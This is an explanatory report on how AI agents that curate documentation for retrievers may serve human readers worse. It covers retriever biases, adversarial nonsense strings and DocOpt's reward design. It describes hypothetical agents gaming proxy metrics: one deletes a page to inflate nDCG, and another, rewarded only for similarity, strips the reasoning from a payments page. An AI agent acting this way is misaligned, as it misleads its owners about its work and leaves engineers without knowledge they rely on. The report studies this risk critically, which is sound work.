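# Writing for retrievers versus human readers in AI-curated documentation

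## How retrievers and people read the same documentation

Documentation records how an organisation's systems and procedures work. It includes manuals, policies, setup guides and notes on past decisions. Employees and customers read it directly. A search component called a retriever now also finds passages in it and passes them to a large language model (an AI system that generates text), which uses them to answer questions.

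Some organisations now let AI agents maintain the documentation as well. A curation agent edits, splits, merges, links or deletes documents in the organisation's store, sometimes with a person approving each change. The easiest way to judge its work is to check how well the retriever finds the right passages afterwards. But people may not understand a text that software finds easily, and most research on the subject measures either retrieval or human understanding, not both.

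An invented example makes the difference concrete. Suppose a company's store has a page headed "Payment attempts":

> The payment service makes at most three attempts to charge a card. The bank locks an account after five failed attempts, and the client library silently adds one attempt to the limit we set. If we set the limit to four, a failing card would get the account locked.

Now suppose a shorter version stands beside it:

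> Maximum attempts: 3

Someone who only has to type a number into a configuration file is better off with the short version. The full page is more useful when something changes. Suppose a colleague wants to raise the cap to four because too many renewals fail. An engineer who has read the full page can work out that the number of attempts is the cap plus one, so a cap of four means five failures and a locked account. The engineer can also tell that four failures in the bank's log under a cap of three are not a bug, and can handle other cases that nobody wrote down. If the bank moved its threshold to eight, the cap could go up to six, and if a new version of the library stopped adding its extra attempt, a cap of four would be safe.

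An engineer who sees only the fragment can't tell whether the number three is a technical limit, a guess or a forgotten default, and so has little reason to leave it alone. The reasoning context of a documented fact or rule is the reasons, conditions, exceptions and history that explain why it holds. On this page, the reasoning context is everything after the first sentence.

### From page to answer

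The standard way to connect documents to a language model is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. Before any question arrives, the system splits the text into chunks, converts each chunk into a list of numbers, and stores the lists in a database. It then converts each question the same way, retrieves the chunks whose numbers are most similar, and inserts those chunks into the model's prompt.

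Splitting comes first because the embedding models that do the converting cut off any input beyond a maximum length, as *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains. The crudest method cuts the text after a fixed number of characters. Cutting the payments page every 100 characters ends the first piece just after the "f" of "five". That piece contains the cap of three and the fact that the bank locks accounts, but the threshold is in the next one. Other methods cut at paragraph boundaries, or where the similarity between neighbouring sentences drops. Parent-child chunking matches the question against small pieces but returns the larger section around the best match, so a match on the page's first sentence would also return the bank's rule.

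*A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) found that retrieval worked best, on average, with chunks of two neighbouring paragraphs. The study tested 36 ways of splitting texts from six fields, including law, health and physics, with five embedding models, for 1,080 combinations in all. A language model graded how far each retrieved chunk supported a reference answer. The paragraph pairs averaged 0.459 on a ranking score (nDCG@5, explained below), compared with 0.244 for 100-character slices. They put a fully supporting chunk in first place for about 24% of questions, compared with 2 to 3% for the slices. Some of that gap probably comes from length alone, since 100 characters can rarely support an answer that needs several facts. The experiment involved no human readers, but it counts against the simplest version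 of the worry, that optimising for retrieval must always favour fragments.

The list of numbers that stands for a text is its embedding. A dense retriever ranks chunks by the similarity of embeddings and not by shared words, usually with cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{|q|\,|d|}$$

To compute the cosine similarity of two lists of numbers, a retriever multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the length of each list, treated as an arrow in space. The result is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

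Suppose embeddings have just two numbers, the first for the limit on payment attempts and the second for bank rules. The question "How many times do we try a payment?" and the fragment are both at (1, 0), so their cosine similarity is 1. The full page covers both topics and is at (1, 1), so its similarity to the question is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The page ranks below the fragment because it also contains the explanation about bank rules.

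This simplification is rather loaded. The models that Shaukat and colleagues used produce between 64 and 1,024 numbers per text, and no single number stands for a topic anyone could name. A real model also might not place "Maximum attempts: 3" clearly near payments, since the words don't mention payments and would fit a login page just as well.

The effect behind the toy example does exist, though. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, considered a text whose embedding is the average of the embeddings of its $k$ sentences, each of length one. They proved that the average distance between the text and its own sentences is

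$$C_{\text{mean}} = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\,C_{\text{pair}}}$$

where distance means one minus cosine similarity and $C_{\text{pair}}$ is the average distance among the sentences themselves. The toy page is the case of two sentences with nothing in common: $k = 2$ and $C_{\text{pair}} = 1$ give a distance of 0.29, hence the score of 0.71. But a bank's lock after failed payments is hardly unrelated to a limit on payment attempts. If the two sentences had a similarity of 0.6, the formula would give the page about 0.89.

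Real models do not average the embeddings of separate sentences, so Gao and colleagues also joined sentences from scientific papers in groups of ten and encoded each group together. The more the sentences in a group differed, the further the group's embedding was from theirs (a rank correlation of 0.88). On this account, mixing topics lowers a page's score, and explanation lowers it only when it brings in a new topic, which good explanations often do.

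*Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) defines an index of this loss. The index is the best chunk's score minus the whole document's score, divided by the best chunk's score minus the average chunk's score (plus a tiny constant to avoid division by zero). It is 0 when the whole document scores as well as its best chunk and 1 when it scores the same as the average chunk. For the toy page, cut into its two topics, the index is (1 − 0.707)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.59. A curation agent could remove the loss by splitting the page into those two chunks. For this question, the chunk on the cap would then score 1 and the chunk on the bank's rule would score 0.

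A cosine score of 0.71 is neither high nor low in itself, because scores depend on the embedding model and the length of the text. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), random pairs of comments had an average similarity of 0.924 under one model and 0.111 under another. Under a third, the average rose from 0.452 to 0.612 when the same comments were 150 words long instead of ten. Scores are useful for ranking chunks under one model, though length alone may change the ranking.

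In the last step, the system pastes the top few chunks, often five, into the prompt. Weber points out that in this basic form of RAG, the language model plays no part in the search. If the only payments chunk it receives is "Maximum attempts: 3", the model, like the engineer with the fragment, can report the cap but has no basis for deciding whether four attempts would be safe.

Newer systems are less rigid. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) gave a model tools to search repeatedly, open documents and find passages inside them. On BRIGHT, a public retrieval benchmark, its recall from the first result alone was 49.6%, which is 21.8 percentage points above the best embedding-only system. Such an agent could start from the fragment, open the full page and find the bank's rule, if nobody had deleted it.

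### Scoring a ranking

To compare two versions of a store, engineers can run the same questions against both and score the rankings. A standard score is nDCG@k, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first $k$ results. Someone, or some model, gives each result a grade $g$ for relevance, for example 0, 1 or 2. Each grade counts for less the further down its result stands, and the total is then divided by the best total that any order could reach:

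$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{ideal DCG@}k}$$

Suppose the question is "Can we raise the payment cap to four?" and the retriever returns three results in this order: the fragment (grade 1, on topic but doesn't answer the question), a page about refunds (grade 0) and the full payments page (grade 2). The divisors for the three places are 1, 1.585 and 2, so the total is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The best order (grades 2, 1, 0) would give 2 + 0.63 = 2.63. The nDCG@3 is therefore 2/2.63, or 0.76.

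A curation agent could raise this score to 1.00 by improving the full page until it ranks first, with the fragment second. It could also delete the full page, which would leave the fragment, already ranked first, as the best document. If the scoring software then calculates the ideal from the remaining documents, the actual and ideal totals are both 1, and the store gets a perfect score on a question it can no longer answer. If the software keeps the old ideal of 2.63, the score drops to 0.38, as it should. Shaukat and colleagues pooled the grades from all their splitting methods before computing the ideal, which gives some protection against the inflated score. Anyone scoring an agent that is allowed to delete documents should check which ideal the software uses.

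Even without that trap, nDCG is an imperfect guide to what a RAG system will answer. It gives less weight to lower-ranked results, which suits a person who scans a list and may stop early, but a language model takes in all the chunks together. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave six models one relevant passage along with four irrelevant ones. Answer accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower when the irrelevant passages were misleading rather than harmless, a difference nDCG ignores. An alternative score that accounts for distraction correlated up to 36% better with answer accuracy. According to Trappolini and colleagues, most practitioners who evaluate retrieval by itself still use nDCG and similar metrics.

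### What curation agents do, and what their owners count

SharePoint, Microsoft's software for company intranets, has a mild form of automated curation. According to Microsoft's *Improve your SharePoint site with Copilot in SharePoint*, the tool suggests demoting pages that nobody has viewed or edited for a set time, lists searches that found nothing relevant and proposes new content for them, and offers to repair broken links. A person accepts or dismisses each suggestion. A demoted page keeps its address but ranks lower in the results that people and agents see. The payments page would be a likely candidate for demotion, because people need it only when they want to change the cap, which might happen once in three years.

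Other agents write documentation. GitHub (2026) describes one that drafts it for Aspire, a Microsoft product for software developers, whenever a code change is merged. Over 30 days, the agent ran 396 times and proposed 82 changes to the documentation. Engineers who knew the features reviewed the drafts, and all 82 were merged, at a median of 44.8 hours after the code change. GitHub gives no figures on whether developers could use a feature after reading about it. A reviewer who already understands a feature can catch errors, but will find it harder to notice when a draft lacks an explanation that a newcomer needs.

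In some research systems, a score of this sort trains the agent itself. In *DeepRefine*, Huang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built an agent that repairs structured knowledge bases, including wikis that other agents maintain. The agent tries to answer a question from the knowledge base and, if it can't at first, works out what is missing, wrong or redundant. It then adds or deletes links between items, or replaces an item. Its reward is how much the edit increases the word overlap between another model's answers and a reference answer. The reward doesn't measure how useful the knowledge base is to a human reader. If every question in the log were "How many attempts do we make?", the reward would be the same whether or not the knowledge base included the bank's rule.

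Owners have ordinary reasons to count such things. Once a team has a set of questions and grades, it can rescore the whole store after every edit, and a language model can do the grading. Searches are also logged automatically. GitBook's *Documentation teams already have the data leadership wants* (2026) recommends starting with searches that return no results, which takes about 20 minutes, and reports that 49% of documentation teams track no internal metrics. In another GitBook survey, 39.4% of teams tracked no metrics for the documentation their users read, 38% relied on written feedback and 35% on page views. GitBook sells documentation software with built-in analytics, so it has an interest in these numbers, but they fit the general picture that many teams measure nothing and that the most readily available data is about searches and clicks.

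The search log doesn't record whether readers understood what they found. If an engineer finds the fragment, sees no reason not to raise the cap to four, does so and locks a customer's account, the log will still count the search as a success. To catch this beforehand, the company would need a reader task test, which checks whether people who have the document can do or explain what it is meant to teach them. The company would have to find suitable readers, write the tasks, mark the answers, and repeat the test whenever the page changes.

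### When the measure becomes the target

A retrieval score is a proxy metric, a measurable substitute for the organisation's real goal. It can rise even as results on that goal get worse. Here, nDCG is a proxy for the accuracy of the model's answers, which is itself a proxy for whether staff end up knowing what they need to know. The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975.

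Taken literally, Goodhart's law is too strong. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) separates several outcomes. It writes the goal as $G = M + \xi$, where $M$ is the proxy and $\xi$ the discrepancy, and it treats optimisation as looking only at cases where $M$ exceeds a rising threshold $m$. If $G$ stays correlated with $M$ and climbs to its maximum, there is no Goodhart problem. In the strong case, the expected value of $G$ falls as $m$ rises. Suppose we produced a thousand rewrites of the payments page, kept those above a certain retrieval score, and tested how well people understood them. If we then raised the minimum score and tested again, understanding could go up or down, and the law does not settle which in advance.

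*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways a proxy can fail, taken from earlier work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In regressional failure, the mildest kind, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so the top-scoring rewrite owes part of its score to quirks of the test questions and is slightly worse than its score suggests. In causal failure, the two correlate, but neither causes the other. Clear pages tend to name their subject, for example, but pasting the subject's name into every sentence does not make a page clear. Adversarial failure requires someone with an interest of their own, such as a department that wants its pages at the top of every search.

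Extremal failure looks like the most serious of these for curation agents. It occurs when optimisation pushes the text outside the range where the correlation was observed. If well-written pages have been easy to retrieve so far, those were pages that people wrote. An agent that revises the payments page forty times for a better score may produce text that no person would have written, and the earlier correlation is no guide to text like that. Weak optimisation may not reveal the problem, so a short pilot with a few light edits could look fine and show little about the effects of a year of continuous rewriting.

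### Two positions

One view is that there is little real conflict between writing for retrievers and writing for people. Kapa's *Writing documentation for AI*, a guide from a company that sells question-answering over documentation, says that documentation that works for AI is "just great documentation". On this view, the best version of the payments page names the payment service, gives the cap and puts the reason next to it, which helps the retriever, the model and the engineer. Most edits that raise the score would also be ones a good human editor would have made anyway. In the chunking experiment, whole paragraphs did better than slices, which fits this view at least for machines.

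The opposing view is that the two audiences need different text, and that serving one makes the text worse for the other. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) shares part of this view. It describes organisational knowledge as written mainly for people and scattered over many formats, and identifies the challenge as converting it into a form that agents can use directly. This does not show that people lose anything, but they do if the converted version replaces the source text, which people read and which counts as authoritative. A supporter of this view would expect an agent under steady pressure to improve its score to cut the bank's rule eventually, because the rule makes the text match the common question less closely and hardly anyone asks about it.

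Both could be right at different strengths of optimisation. Much also depends on the test questions. If they include "Can we raise the cap to four?" and the scorer does not reward deletion, the bank's rule helps the score and the agent has a reason to keep it. Questions taken from a search log will rarely include that one, because the log contains only what people have already thought to ask.

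## Controlled tests of what embedding retrievers reward

Which of these views is right depends partly on what makes a retriever score a document highly. Ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to this because relevant and irrelevant pages differ in dozens of ways. A controlled test keeps the question fixed and compares two documents that differ in one feature. The tests below measure only retrievers and involved no human readers.

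### Pairs of documents that differ in one feature

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built their document pairs from Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked simple facts, each with a subject, a relation and an answer. A template turns the relation into a question, such as "Where was Albert Einstein educated?", and exactly one sentence in the article, called the evidence sentence, contains both the subject and the answer. For each of 250 questions per setting, the researchers made two documents that answered it equally well by changing the text around the evidence sentence or how that sentence named the subject.

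One of the questions is "What series is Lost Verizon part of?" The first document consists of a single sentence: "'Lost Verizon' is the second episode of The Simpsons twentieth season." The second document opens with the same sentence, then gives the broadcast date and a summary of the plot, in which Bart envies his friends' phones. Retrievers tended to give the one-sentence version the higher score. The other pairs followed the same plan:

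| Feature | Document with the higher score | Document with the lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | The evidence sentence alone | The evidence sentence, then other sentences from the article |
| Position | The evidence sentence comes first | The evidence sentence comes last |
| Literal match | Names the subject as the question does ("NYC") | Uses another form of the name ("New York City") |
| Repetition | The evidence sentence, then two sentences that name the subject | The evidence sentence, then two sentences that don't |

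The main tests covered six older dense retrievers, published between 2021 and 2023: two versions of Contriever, two of Dragon, and one each of COCO-DR and RetroMAE. All but the plain version of Contriever were trained on labelled search data, mostly MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions with passages marked as relevant.

To decide whether a difference in scores was more than noise, the researchers used a paired t-test. For each question, they subtracted the second document's score from the first's. The test statistic is the average of these differences divided by its standard error:

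$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of pairs. With 250 pairs, a $t$ beyond 1.97 in either direction would occur less than 5% of the time if the feature had no effect. Suppose the first document scores 0.02 higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10. Then $t$ is about 3.2. If the average stays at 0.02 but the standard deviation is only 0.02, $t$ rises to about 15.8. A large $t$ therefore means that the effect is consistent, and it could still be small.

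All four features had effects well beyond that threshold. For literal matches, Fayyaz and colleagues report a $t$ of 14.4 for the fine-tuned Contriever and 16.6 for Dragon+ when the question and one document both used the short form of a name. Brevity, literal matching and position had the strongest effects, and repetition had a weaker one. When the researchers compared documents with and without the answer, most of the retrievers, especially the two Dragon models, tended to score the document with the answer higher, but this effect was often less consistent than those of the surface features. The plain Contriever tended to score the document without the answer higher.

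The brevity result is the most worrying for documentation, since explanations take up space. But the extra sentences in the long documents never named the subject of the question, so the test can't separate a penalty for length from a penalty for text about something else. The researchers suggest that unrelated content "pollutes" the single embedding, which fits the finding that mixing topics moves a text's embedding away from those of its own sentences. *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that length alone matters. It measured how much adding chunks of different lengths to the collection harmed a ranking, and found no significant length bias in a dense retriever that stores one embedding per chunk. If length alone doesn't matter, an explanation that stays close to the subject of the question might do little harm to a page's ranking.

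Embedding models also have more trouble detecting small changes in meaning in longer text. *ALEE* (2026) changed the meaning of one sentence in a text and tested whether embedding models could tell the altered version from a faithful one. The models' average score was 15.4% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences in one collection, and 16.0% lower in another. If a curation agent garbled the bank's threshold in the middle of a long page, the page's embedding and retrieval score would probably change very little.

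### When the biases combine

Fayyaz and colleagues then combined several biases against the document containing the answer. One question was who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The first document, the foil, repeats the game's name twice and adds that it "received mixed reviews upon its release," but never mentions the publisher. The second document names Ubisoft, but the same four sentences about a town in Nigeria appear both before and after the sentence with the answer.

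The six retrievers gave the higher score to the document with the answer in only 0.4 to 2.4% of the 250 pairs. ColBERTv2, which compares texts piece by piece, did so in 7.6% of pairs, and ReasonIR-8B, a larger retriever from 2025 trained for questions that need reasoning, did so in 8.0%.

These numbers come from a stress test, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary searches fail. A real page would not place text about a video game between passages about a Nigerian town, although careless splitting could produce a chunk that is nearly as incoherent. The same retrievers are reasonably good at normal search. Apart from the plain Contriever, they scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on nDCG@10 when finding answers among 2.7 million passages. The researchers also examined 60 ordinary retrieval failures. A long document contributed to 33 of them, a missing answer to 19, literal matching to 11,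 repetition to six and position to two.

When the retriever chooses the wrong document, the final answers are less accurate. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when it received the document with the evidence. With the foil, it was slightly less accurate than with no document, partly because it sometimes replied that the document didn't contain the information. Its accuracy was also below the no-document level when the foil had a false answer added.

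### Rewriting the question and retraining the retriever

Many RAG systems have a language model rephrase each question before the search. Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, tested whether this weakens the biases. They ran six retrievers on 200 of the document pairs for each bias, for 24 combinations of bias and retriever. Rephrasing cut the average size of $t$ from 8.72 to 4.02 and the number of combinations with a significant bias from 21 to 13. Brevity was still the strongest bias, at 6.62.

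Rephrasing the questions made almost no difference when the biases were combined. On the foil test, three retrievers picked the right document in 0.0%, 0.8% and 2.0% of pairs with the original questions, and in 0.0%, 0.8% and 3.6% with the rephrased ones.

The formula for $t$ helps explain the discrepancy. A smaller $t$ can come from a smaller average difference or a larger spread, and rephrasing seems to have increased the spread. Goyal and colleagues checked this by measuring how closely each retriever's scores tracked the biasing features. After rephrasing, the correlation between a document's score and its repetition of the question's words rose by 112%, and the correlation with the position of the answer rose by 373%. The larger spread therefore made the biases harder to detect, even though the scores depended more on these two features.

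Other methods did better on the foil test. In one, a language model writes an imaginary passage that answers the question, and the retriever searches with the embedding of that passage. This raised COCO-DR's accuracy from 2% to 20%, though RetroMAE reached only 2.8%. The best result, 26% for COCO-DR, required training the language model beforehand on the article the document pair came from. A search system doesn't know in advance which article that is, so the 26% is probably higher than it would achieve in practice.

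Retraining the retriever looks more promising, at least for position bias. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, divided Wikipedia articles into thirds and had a language model write questions that only one third could answer. They then trained eight base models on four sets of about 41,000 questions each. One set drew all its answers from the beginning of the articles, one from the middle, one from the end, and one evenly from all three.

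Each model scored higher when the answer was in the part of the document where its training answers had been. On questions with answers near the start of the text, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 after training on early answers and 0.415 after training on late ones. On questions with answers far into the text, it scored 0.407 after training on early answers and 0.702 after training on late ones. Yu and colleagues measured this effect with a sensitivity index, which is one minus the ratio of the worst position's score to the best position's score. Balanced training reduced the index by 56 to 87%. For Qwen3-0.6B on one benchmark, it fell from 0.409 to 0.068, so the worst position scored only 6.8% below the best.

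The comparison is with the worst of the lopsided training sets, not with a commercial retriever, so the gain in practice may be smaller. Vendors might also leave the bias in, because a vendor who picks the model with the best benchmark scores could pick the biased one. On FEVER, a standard benchmark where most of the evidence comes early, the models trained on early answers averaged 0.491 and the balanced ones 0.357. For now, a curation agent will probably often work with a retriever that rewards early answers.

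### Strings that mean nothing

The biases so far all concern readable text. *NONSENSE* (Gupta, 2026) tested how high an unreadable text's similarity score could go. The experiment starts with a filler string of 256 characters, mostly colons. A program repeatedly changes one character at random and keeps the change only if the string's cosine similarity to the question rises. It rejects any string containing a word from the question that is three or more letters long. After 50,000 proposed changes, the program adds the string to the full collection and checks where it ranks.

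For a claim about treating insomnia with cognitive behavioural therapy, part of the resulting string reads `S0.D mj;l ((le (-?-`. The retriever E5 gave the whole string a similarity of 0.914, compared with 0.854 for the best passage that assessors had judged relevant.

Gupta ran this test on five dense retrievers and seven datasets, with 256 questions for each of the 35 dataset-retriever pairs. The nonsense strings had a higher mean score than the best relevant passages in 32 pairs, and the three exceptions all involved ArguAna, a dataset of arguments and counterarguments. In 28 pairs, the median string ranked first in the whole collection. The newest retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, was not much less vulnerable than the others. It scored the nonsense above the best relevant passage for 42 to 95% of questions, depending on the dataset.

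The strings need a fair amount of optimisation to overtake the best relevant passage. Across three of the retrievers and five datasets, 20.5% had done so after 1,000 proposed changes, 59.1% after 5,000 and 88.6% after 50,000. Random strings almost never did. When Gupta allowed only digits and symbols, the success rate on one dataset fell to between 38 and 57%, so fragments of words may account for part of the effect, but it isn't clear what accounts for the rest.

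An agent that edits documentation would not write strings like these, and a person who saw one would delete it. But the experiment shows that a string can get a high similarity score without meaning anything, which is a very clear example of the extremal failure of a proxy.

### Repeating the question's words

As a control, Gupta also filled strings with repeated words from the question. This needed no optimisation, and it worked at least as well for two of the three retrievers. The results on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, were as follows:

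| Measure | Optimised nonsense | Repeated question words |
|---|---|---|
| Beats the best relevant passage, E5 | 98.4% | 96.9% |
| Beats the best relevant passage, BGE-base | 85.2% | 97.7% |
| Beats the best relevant passage, Contriever | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| Ranks first under BM25 | 0.0% | 98.8% |

BM25 is an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the question. Adding it to a dense retriever would expose the nonsense but not the repetition, because BM25 also rewards repetition.

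The optimised strings also worked mostly on the retriever that had guided the search. When Gupta tried them on a second retriever, they beat its best relevant passage for at most 15.6% of questions on four of the five datasets, but for up to 35% of medical questions. A company could therefore catch much of this over-optimisation by scoring edited pages with a second embedding model that the agent has no access to. That check would do little against repeated words, which worked on all three retrievers.

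ColBERTv2 was less likely than the other retrievers to score nonsense above a relevant passage. It keeps a separate embedding for each piece of a text and matches each piece of the question to the closest piece of the document. It gave the relevant passages a higher mean score on five of the seven datasets, but on the other two, the nonsense scored higher for about 60% of the questions. A reranker, a second model that reads the question and a passage together, scored the relevant passage higher in 94.4% of pairs. On the foil test, ColBERTv2 did only a little better than the other retrievers.

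A string of nothing but keywords is an extreme case. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tried something closer to an edited page by inserting a question at the start of a randomly chosen passage about something else. With one copy of the question, the passage ranked first in the whole collection less than 1% of the time for four of five retrievers, and 6.8% of the time for the fifth. With three copies, it ranked first 12 to 20% of the time and reached the top five 34 to 47% of the time. Three copies of the question's key terms alone put it first in 5 to 9% of cases. (The language models that graded relevance in the same study almost never fell for repeated questions, which matters for the choice of a scorer.)

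These passages had no relevant content, so the figures don't measure how much a relevant page would gain. They do suggest that a single heading phrased as a question is fairly harmless, and that problems begin when a text keeps repeating it.

Rerankers do not reliably correct the preference for repeated keywords. *From Association to Causation* (2026) describes a test with eight topics, each with one document that answered the question and two that only repeated its keywords. A reranker with 568 million parameters improved the answer's average rank from 2.88 to 2.63, but the keyword documents still ranked higher, at an average of 2.06. Eight topics are very few, but the result agrees with the larger experiments on repetition.

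### AI-written text and familiar answers

A curation agent changes a page's style as well as its content, and style alone may affect how a retriever scores the page. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets containing human-written passages and AI-written versions with the same meaning. They compared each kind's share of the top five results, giving more weight to higher ranks. Each of the five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels ranked AI-written text higher overall on all 14 datasets, though often only slightly.

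The general-purpose embedding models varied much more. GTE favoured AI-written text on 13 of the 14 datasets, while BCE favoured human text on 12. Whether an agent's style gives its pages an advantage in retrieval therefore depends on which embedding model the company uses.

Training seems to be the main cause. Huang and colleagues took three retrievers that had not learned from such labels before and trained them on MS MARCO, and all three shifted towards AI-written text. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, found a similar reversal in Contriever. Before training on MS MARCO, its nDCG@1 on SciFact was 27.7% for human text and 22.7% for AI-written text. Afterwards, the scores were 24.0% and 31.0%. Of eight combinations of model and dataset, seven favoured AI-written text after that training, and one narrowly favoured human text.

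The two studies disagree about the mechanism. Huang and colleagues point out that relevant passages in MS MARCO, like AI-written text, tend to be more predictable to a language model than the rest of the collection, so a retriever could learn fluency as a shortcut. But the correlation between predictability and score was tiny, at most 0.033 in size. Xion and Nejdl found that retrievers gave the more predictable of two passages the higher score only about half the time or less. The cause may be some other, unidentified feature of style.

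If a company measures its agent by comparing a page's retrieval scores before and after an edit, the score might rise because the agent improved the page or because the page now sounds like AI. One way to tell would be to have a model paraphrase the old page without changing its content, and use the paraphrase as the baseline.

The bias could also build up over time. When Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on human-written passages from a question-answering dataset, its nDCG@1 was 41.7 for human text and 14.6 for AI-written text. Training it on AI rewrites of the same passages reversed the preference, with scores of 22.1 for human text and 36.7 for AI-written text. A company that fine-tunes its retriever on documentation its agent has already rewritten might therefore push the remaining human-written pages down the ranking. Huang and colleagues reduced the bias by balancing the training examples,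 and also by removing the part of the embedding associated with it.

Newer and larger retrievers also tend to favor the answer their underlying language model expects, a weakness that matters for internal documentation. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) studied eight retrievers, including Qwen3-Embedding models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of sentences identical except for the answer. The more strongly the language model predicted one answer over the other, the larger that answer's advantage in retrieval tended to be (correlations of 0.21 to 0.52). The link persisted even when the sentence with the expected answer described the wrong relation (correlations of 0.13 to 0.30).

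Internal documentation contains many facts that a public language model would be unlikely to predict. If most software in the training data attempts a payment three times and a company's software attempts it nine times, the page that documents this may be slightly harder to find for that reason alone. An agent can't fix this by editing the page unless it changes the fact.

### The payments page under a similarity reward

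None of these experiments involved a curation agent. Fayyaz and colleagues compared fixed pairs of documents, and Gupta's program replaced characters rather than explanations. DocOpt, which trained a rewriter to raise search rankings, comes closer. The description of what an agent would do to the payments page is therefore an inference. It also assumes an extreme case, in which the agent is rewarded only for the similarity between the page and the questions in the search log.

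Suppose the most common question is "How many times do we try a payment?" The page already gives the limit in its first sentence, so the agent would have no reason to move it to suit a retriever with position bias. On many other pages, that bias would be a reason to move the main fact to the top, which most readers would welcome.

Literal matching would lead the agent to use the words in the log. It would change "attempts to charge a card" to "tries a payment", which does readers no harm if the company uses that phrase everywhere. But suppose many people search for "payment retries" instead, and the agent changes the line to "Maximum payment retries: 3". The new line would match their searches better but would be wrong, because three retries after a first attempt make four attempts. An engineer who followed it could set the limit to four, the client library would add its extra attempt, and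 the fifth failure would lock the account.

Brevity and repetition both matter for the sentences about the bank's rule, which mention neither the payment service nor the number of tries that the question asks about. An agent could probably raise the score by deleting them. It could also add the missing words, for example by writing "If we set the payment service's limit on payment tries to four, a failing card would get the account locked," which is clumsy but keeps the reason for the limit. The published $t$-statistics don't show which edit would raise the score more, because they measure how consistent an effect is, not how large. Deletion is easier, though, and a reward based only on similarity to this question gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

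After enough rounds, the page might look like this:

> How many times do we try a payment? The payment service tries a payment three times. Maximum payment tries: 3.

Every statement on the edited page is true. A reviewer who approved the edits one at a time might well have accepted each one as a clarification, including the one that removed the bank's rule as off-topic. Scoring the page with a second embedding model probably wouldn't reveal a problem either, because text that repeated the question's words scored well with every retriever in Gupta's control.

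## Training a rewriter to raise search rankings

DocOpt trains a language model to rewrite documents so that a particular retriever ranks them better. *Document Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning* (Uzan, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) tests it on code, images of pages from reports and lectures, and part of the BRIGHT benchmark, and measures only retrieval.

### How a rewrite earns its reward

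The rewriter first produces a version of every document, and the retriever indexes them. The rewriter then writes eight new versions of a given document. The training program swaps each one into the index in turn, leaves the other documents unchanged, and runs the same questions again. The document answers some of these questions, and the retriever gives it a high score for the others even though it doesn't answer them.

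The reward for a new version $\tilde{d}$ is the average change in nDCG@5 on the relevant questions ($Q^+$) plus the average change on the irrelevant ones ($Q^-$):

$$r(\tilde{d}) = \frac{1}{|Q^+|}\sum_{q \in Q^+}\Delta(q) + \frac{1}{|Q^-|}\sum_{q \in Q^-}\Delta(q)$$

where $\Delta(q)$ is the nDCG@5 for question $q$ with the new version in the index, minus the nDCG@5 with the current one. The formula uses nothing but rankings, so the method also works with commercial retrievers whose internals are secret.

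Suppose the payments page is the only page that answers "How many times do we try a payment?" and ranks second for it. The nDCG@5 is then 1/log₂3, or 0.63. The irrelevant question is "How do we refund a payment?" For that one, the refunds page ranks first and the payments page second, so the nDCG@5 is 1. Each of these rewrites moves the payments page up to first place for its own question:

| Rewrite of the payments page | Change on its own question | Change on the refund question | Reward |
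|---|---|---|---|
| Says "tries a payment" instead of "attempts to charge a card" | +0.37 | 0 | +0.37 |
| Repeats "payment" in every sentence and overtakes the refunds page | +0.37 | −0.37 | 0 |
| Deletes the sentences about the bank | +0.37 | 0 | +0.37 |

Including an irrelevant question makes this a better reward than similarity alone, because a page gains nothing by outranking other pages on questions it doesn't answer. But a rewrite that drops the reason for the limit earns the same reward as one that only changes a phrase.

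Adding "Can we raise the cap to four?" to the relevant questions might not penalize deleting the bank's rule. Suppose the current page ranks first for that question. If deleting the rule dropped the page to third, the question's nDCG@5 would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the total reward would be (0.37 − 0.50)/2, or about −0.07. But if no other page mentions the cap, the shortened page would probably stay first, and its reward would be 0.18, the same as for a page that kept the rule. The relevance labels stay with the document when its wording changes, so a page still counts as the right result after a rewrite removes the answer.

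Missing labels could also do harm, because Uzan and colleagues treat a question as irrelevant to a document if it scores highly for that document but has no label linking the two. If someone had labelled only a page about the bank as the answer to the question about the cap, and the payments page ranked above it, the reward would favour rewrites that pushed the payments page down.

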